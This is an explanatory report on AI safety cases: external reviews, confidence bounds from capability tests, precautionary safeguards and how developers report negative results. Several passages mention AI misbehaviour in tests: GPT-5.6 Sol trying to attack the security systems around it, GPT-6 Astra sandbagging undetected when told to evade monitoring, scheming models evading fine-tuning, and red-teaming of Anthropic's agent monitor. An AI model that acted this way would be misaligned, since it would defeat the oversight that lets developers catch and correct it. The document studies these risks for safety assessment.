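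The second counter-case mentions a better example, the French bank Société Générale. In 2008, the bank lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions taken by one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel. He had deliberately hidden them while under ordinary oversight, and the loss was well above the reviewers' minimum. The match is imperfect because Kerviel was trying to make money, not to cause harm. DeepMind could also reply that he was unusually good at hiding his trades, which is roughly what its premise would predict.

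An experiment would be more informative than any of these examples. DeepMind could ask people to insert harmless but realistic faults into code awaiting review, then count how many the reviewers catch and how often they suspect sabotage. A high detection rate would support DeepMind's comparison with employees, but if many faults got through, the stealth threshold would be too high.

### What the two reviews changed

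METR's draft list of disagreements led to exchanges in which Anthropic's staff answered its objections. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and describe the question more accurately, but Anthropic did not change its conclusion. METR could not settle whether AI research is a good early proxy for other fields, because it lacks expertise in subjects such as biological weapons. It also left open how much a model could accelerate research without automating all of it.

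Barrett and colleagues had almost no exchange of this kind. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review doesn't mention any comments on the draft, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, so readers can't tell whether the missing hazard log and description of oversight are unpublished or don't exist. The review produced recommendations for future reviewers and developers, but there is no public sign that DeepMind changed its case.

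The DeepMind review was even later than METR's. DeepMind published its case in May 2025 and meant it to cover successors for about four months, but the review is dated 27 April 2026. The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's full-time work, and covered only one round of objections. A company that wanted such a review before release would have to start it during development.

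Neither team ran new tests for its review. METR could draw on earlier measurements of Opus 4.6, whereas Barrett and colleagues worked from published documents. Those documents let them show that DeepMind's evidence was too weak for its conclusion, but they could not determine whether Gemini could scheme.

Barrett and colleagues worry that their published criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases, since reviewers can't criticise a safety case they haven't seen. They recommend publishing safety cases under the organisation's name instead of its employees' names, which would make criticism less personal. Companies would still have an incentive not to publish, but a regulator could remove it by requiring publication.

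Hands-on work at Anthropic led to more visible changes. The blog ai.rud.is (2026) reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which are now patched. An attacker can demonstrate a flaw in a safeguard like this by exploiting it, but someone who doubts a survey has no equally conclusive way to show that it is wrong.

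Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, gave outsiders another chance to examine its claims about automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

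## Deciding what to do about the remaining doubt

Even good tests and a serious challenge usually leave some doubt about a negative result. Someone must still decide whether to release the model, with what protections and for how long. They have seven main options, which they can combine.

| Option | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the doubt and give a reason | The doubt is small, or the possible harm is limited | The reason may be an excuse |
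| Test more | A feasible test could change the decision | More trials repeat any flaw in the test |
| Keep a margin below the threshold | Capability is rising at a fairly predictable pace | A sudden jump can use up the margin |
| Apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution | The safeguards work and cost little compared with the possible harm | Legitimate users bear the cost if the safeguards are needless |
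| Restrict access | A small group of users gains most of the benefit | It is impossible once the weights are public |
| Set an expiry date | The model's tools or its likely attackers will change | Somebody has to act when the date arrives |
| Withhold a conclusion | The test may have been unable to detect the capability | It leaves open what happens in the meantime |

### An example in which the bound is too high

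Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can break into a well-defended business network without human help. The model attacks 60 simulated networks and fails every time, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 4.9% on its success rate. The company's head of safety wanted a bound of 1% or less.

The true bound is higher still, because the scoring software might miss some successes. The testers gave it recordings of ten successful attacks by human experts and it recognised all ten, but that shows only that it recognises at least 74% of successes. Dividing 4.9% by 0.74 gives a bound of 6.6%. Confidence in this figure is at least 90%, not 95%, because either of the two bounds used to calculate it could be wrong.

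If she orders more tests, she will need 403 clean networks in total to reach 1%. Recordings are much cheaper than simulated networks, and 90 more of them would save 95 networks. If the software recognises 100 recordings out of 100, it catches at least 97% of successes, and 308 clean networks are enough. But even a model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half her limit, would break into at least one of the 248 additional networks about 71% of the time.

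She could instead accept the 6.6% bound if she has a good reason. For example, she might argue that a failed attack alerts the defenders, so an attacker gets only one or two tries at each target. A security expert can check that claim, unlike "the risk seems low". But the argument covers only attackers who want a particular target, since a criminal willing to break into any network could try hundreds.

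The company may already have stronger safeguards that it built for another model. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that this model is over her limit. This is her own judgement, and a different quantity from the 6.6% bound. Suppose also that applying the safeguards loses 20 units of value if the model is safe and prevents a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. The expected benefit is 5% of 1,000, or 50, and the expected loss is 95% of 20, or 19, so she should apply them. If they would prevent only a quarter of the 1,000, the expected benefit falls to 12.5, which is less than 19, and they are no longer worth applying.

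The company could instead release the model only to 40 security firms it has vetted. This leaves far fewer potential attackers and gives defenders a head start. But if the company plans to publish the weights, it won't be able to enforce safeguards or access limits, so it has to find better evidence, accept the doubt or keep the weights private.

Finally, suppose the challenger discovers that a faulty firewall setting had blocked every route into the simulated networks. The 60 failures then give no evidence about the model's ability, and the company should report that the test was inconclusive. It also needs a rule for whether it may release the model before it has a valid result. If it may release the model as though it had passed, a broken test gives the company the same permission as a pass on a sound test.

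### Margins and expiry dates

A bound applies to the model and tools that the testers used, and users will build better tools after release. Suppose these double the model's success rate every four months. If the limit is L, the bound is b and the doubling time is T, the finding holds for

T × log₂(L/b)

A bound of exactly 1% would therefore expire at once, while a bound of 0.5% would last four months and one of 0.125% would last a year. With the better-checked scoring software, the 0.5% bound takes 616 clean networks and the 0.125% bound takes 2,468. Because the number of networks needed grows quickly as the margin widens, setting a short expiry date and testing again is often more practical.

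Google DeepMind uses a similar idea in its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In the first version, from May 2024, it aimed to retest whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the second version, from February 2025, it added an "alert threshold" to its early-warning tests. A model that crosses this threshold might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. If a model stays below it, the company assumes the result will hold until then. In the network example, with a limit of 1% and a test every four months, the alert threshold would be a bound of 0.5%.

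The weak point is the forecast of how fast capability will grow. Anthropic's policy once mentioned a sixfold buffer in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving smoothly. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush elicitation. Each decision is defensible, but a longer interval calls for a larger buffer, and Anthropic had just said it could not measure the buffer reliably.

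Later versions of DeepMind's framework rely less on a single threshold. Version 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes broader assessments that include an explicit decision about whether a risk is acceptable. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). A lower tier like this lets a company start adding protections without predicting when a model will reach the critical level.

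### Safeguards before proof: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 depended on where its policy put the burden of proof. The policy required those protections if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it, so doubt alone was enough to require them. Anthropic nevertheless described the decision as proactive, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

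A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached the level differs from one that the company merely treats as having reached it. Users would notice no difference on the day of release, but in the second case the company has kept the option of reversing its decision later.

Anthropic had this option only because it had prepared. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the protections even though Claude Sonnet 3.7, then its most recent model, did not need them. The protections included classifiers to block help with long weapons-related tasks and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Anthropic kept the blocking narrow and did not try to suppress widely available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It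 accepted that the classifiers would still sometimes block legitimate questions.

The company also had to rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger protections. A developer that takes precautions at one level still has to make a negative claim about the next level up. Opus 5.5 likewise has CB-1 protections and a negative finding for CB-2.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is OpenAI's threshold for High. The results were mixed:

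- It was the best model tested at correcting faulty laboratory procedures, but still scored below the median expert's 42%.
- It answered four of ten questions that called for exhaustive literature searches, whereas o3 averaged 1.5.
- Seven biosecurity experts thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but also that its errors could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

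OpenAI's main reason for caution was that its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High. Each new model had improved only a little, but small improvements could add up and take a model over the threshold. A developer that clears every model because it is barely better than the last could fail to notice when one crosses it.

A precautionary classification is only as useful as the safeguards that come with it. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. OpenAI's included refusals and a system that flags suspicious requests for expert review. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the classification as an example for other developers. A less favourable post, *ChatGPT Agent*, notes that OpenAI did not state whether it had the security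 controls its own policy requires at High. It adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

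On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of capability for Astra. It had reached that view the night before, from expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. Without waiting for a firmer finding, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, monitored its reasoning during training and testing, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

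The doubt lasted 25 days, until OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

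This is strong evidence, but the published examples come from browsers and an operating system, and the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so a positive finding also requires some extrapolation. A mistaken positive finding would have lost OpenAI time and sales, whereas a mistaken negative one could have given attackers the capability.

OpenAI initially restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. The precautions also inconvenience ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may wrongly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

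Once OpenAI had conceded that Astra had the capability, its case for release depended on reassuring evidence about its safeguards and the model's behavior. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

### How developers word findings of absence, and how they revise them

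OpenAI wrote that Astra made no such attempts "in these tests" and that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions. Six days after publication, it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. This warning matters because the same document reports that Astra, when told to evade monitoring, could underperform on tests without being detected.

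OpenAI wrote that it had "not seen evidence" that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The value of that statement depends on how hard OpenAI looked. In its 2026 cards, Anthropic more often gives a verdict, such as that Opus 5.5 does not have CB-2 capabilities, and sometimes states how confident it is. It wrote that the judgement on Mythos 5 was much less clear than earlier ones, which is more useful to a reader than another assurance that it had found nothing.

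How a company words its doubt matters less than what it does next. OpenAI wrote "We do not have definitive evidence" when explaining its decision to apply safeguards to ChatGPT agent as though it were dangerous. Another company could use the same phrase to justify releasing a model with no extra safeguards.

Developers also change findings after they publish them. OpenAI had reported that a version of o3 with web browsing scored 43% at correcting laboratory procedures, just above the median expert. It later removed more questions whose answers the model could look up, and the score fell below the expert's, which was reassuring. Anthropic's disclosure in October 2024 was less so. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers, and so could have underestimated the model's capabilities. Anthropic considered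 the risk of a serious underestimate low and did not withdraw its conclusions.

Neither company reversed a negative finding in these cases. A flaw in the elicitation should at least reopen the finding, because people who relied on it were trusting that the testers had made a proper effort to elicit the capability. A developer could mark the finding "under review" until it has repeated the tests, and state which safeguards apply until then.

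### Whether routine precaution makes thresholds meaningless

If a developer adds safeguards whenever it has a doubt, it may end up treating nearly every new model as above the threshold. Users and regulators could then no longer use the threshold to tell which models are dangerous. Developers might also stop paying for tests that could no longer affect their decisions. There is some sign of this pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-5, where it explained the High classification of gpt-5-thinking in almost exactly the words it had used for ChatGPT agent.

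A run of precautionary verdicts near a threshold has an innocent explanation, because a company that can't rule out a capability in one model probably won't be able to rule it out in a better one. The threshold also served its purpose in these cases, since it determined when the extra safeguards began. The Astra case shows that a company can keep testing after it takes precautions, because OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite finding in less than a month.

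The objection does show that a developer should publish both what it found and how it will treat the model. Readers who see only "High", rather than "Not established, treated as High", cannot tell that the capability was not established. The developer should also compare the consequences of its options in each case, as in the network example. A 2% doubt may justify mild safeguards against a catastrophe, but it would not justify withdrawing a useful model from hospitals.

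Critics from the other side worry that discretion lets developers dismiss doubts too easily. A company can call almost any problem minor, and the person who makes that decision often wants the release to go ahead. For example, when Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found four shortcomings, including the missing elicitation methods and the unproven buffer, and judged that all of them posed minimal risk. It may have been right, but readers had little evidence beyond the company's own assurance.

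A stricter rule, such as "no release while any objection is open", would block every model, because some objections cannot be settled by any test. Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, instead treats the main claim as unsupported until the developer has either refuted each objection or explicitly accepted it as residual doubt. This does not prevent bad decisions, but it requires developers to make them openly.

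### Ranking the objections that remain

A developer with 20 open objections and two weeks has to choose where to start. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose that it first deal with objections to the logic of the argument, and then with any that would force large changes to the argument or the system. It would rank the rest by a score:

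(w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the objection holds. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the developer refuted the objection, and effort is the work needed to settle it. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect the team's priorities.

The paper applies the score to one claim in a safety case about cyberattacks, that the company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. One objection is that new kinds of attack launched without AI have gone undetected for many weeks. This objection has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so it scores 1.38. The other objection is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. It has a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, so it scores 0.85 and ranks second. These inputs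 are invented for illustration.

The formula has two faults. The weight on effort divides every score by the same number, so it can't change the order, even though Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team short of resources may want to give effort more weight. And because the formula adds probability to impact, an objection that is likely to hold can rank first even if it has no effect on confidence. Suppose two objections each take an effort of 0.5. One is 90% likely to hold but has no impact, and the other is 40% likely to hold and has an impact of 0.3. The first scores 1.8 and the second 1.4. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights, but it would be simpler to ask which objections would change the decision if they held, and to start with the one that takes the least effort.

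### Numbers or words

The same paper shows why it is hard to quantify confidence in a whole argument. The seven-day claim depends on seven components. If they are independent and must all be true, the company needs about 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the claim, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With the paper's lower illustrative figures, between 60% and 90% for each component, confidence in the claim falls to about 17%.

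This calculation also penalises thoroughness. A developer who splits a vague step into three explicit ones multiplies more numbers and gets a lower overall confidence, although the argument may be better. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence, but somebody has to judge how independent they are.

The component figures are uncertain too. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts and estimate how likely each objection was to hold. Over ten runs, the averages varied by only a few percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but it could still be inaccurate, because the models could make the same mistake every time. The panel gave its lowest probability, 19%, to the objection that a scheming model could get around fine-tuning. The later work on exploration hacking makes that objection harder to dismiss, at least for reinforcement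 learning.

Verbal grades, such as METR's scale for objections from minor to critical, avoid false precision and make progress easy to follow. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. But a phrase such as "very low but not negligible", which Anthropic used for the risk itself, could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another.

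It is sensible to use numbers for whatever the testers counted and words for judgements, provided each verbal grade has a stated consequence for the decision. A decision-maker who needs an overall probability can give one as a personal estimate. Barrett and colleagues also advise stating the probability of the bad outcome, because people take more risks when they hear the probability of the good one. "There is a 10% chance that the model has this capability" is therefore better than "we are 90% confident that it does not".

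### A minimum report for a negative result

Many published findings leave out basic facts. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, give the example of Llama 3.1. Meta's public account of its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons was one sentence saying it had not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actors' abilities. Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards, which is a serious gap for a model with public weights.

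A reader could judge most negative results from seven entries. The table gives them for the network example, assuming the company went on to run the 616 networks needed for a four-month finding.

| Entry | Network example |
|---|---|
| Claim | This version of the model, with the listed tools and no human help, can break into fewer than 1% of well-defended business networks |
| Trials | 616 different networks, one attempt at each, no successes |
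| Elicitation | Refusals removed, best available scaffolding, fine-tuning on 50 expert solutions |
| Detection rate | The software recognised 100 of 100 known successes, so at least 97%; no capable model was available as a positive control |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.5%, with at least 90% confidence |
| Open objections | Significant: the simulated networks had no employees whom the model could trick into revealing passwords |
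| Expiry | Four months after the test, or sooner if new scaffolding doubles the model's score on easier networks |

The open objection shows why the bound should never appear alone. If real attackers often begin by deceiving an employee, the 0.5% figure is accurate but doesn't measure the relevant risk. METR asked Anthropic to state clearly which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. Such a statement would help here.

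Each open objection also needs its own record. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and proposes 16 criteria for such a record, including who raised the objection and how, which version of the system it applies to, what risk remains after any fix, and what event should prompt another review. The paper also recommends that developers keep rejected objections, along with the replies, so that later reviewers can check the reasoning. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two case studies, and the method comes from work on physical systems such as drones, so nobody yet knows whether AI developers would find it practical.

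The person who accepts the remaining doubt should sign the report and give their reason for accepting it. If the finding reaches its expiry date without a new test, it should lapse and the stronger safeguards should apply automatically. Otherwise, a company could rely on an old result indefinitely without retesting.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, especially in biology, where a good description of the test might help an attacker. Bowen and colleagues suggest that in such cases developers give full methods and results to government bodies and tell the public, at a minimum, whether the model crossed each threshold. A company can usually publish the number of trials, the bound and the expiry date without revealing the tasks.
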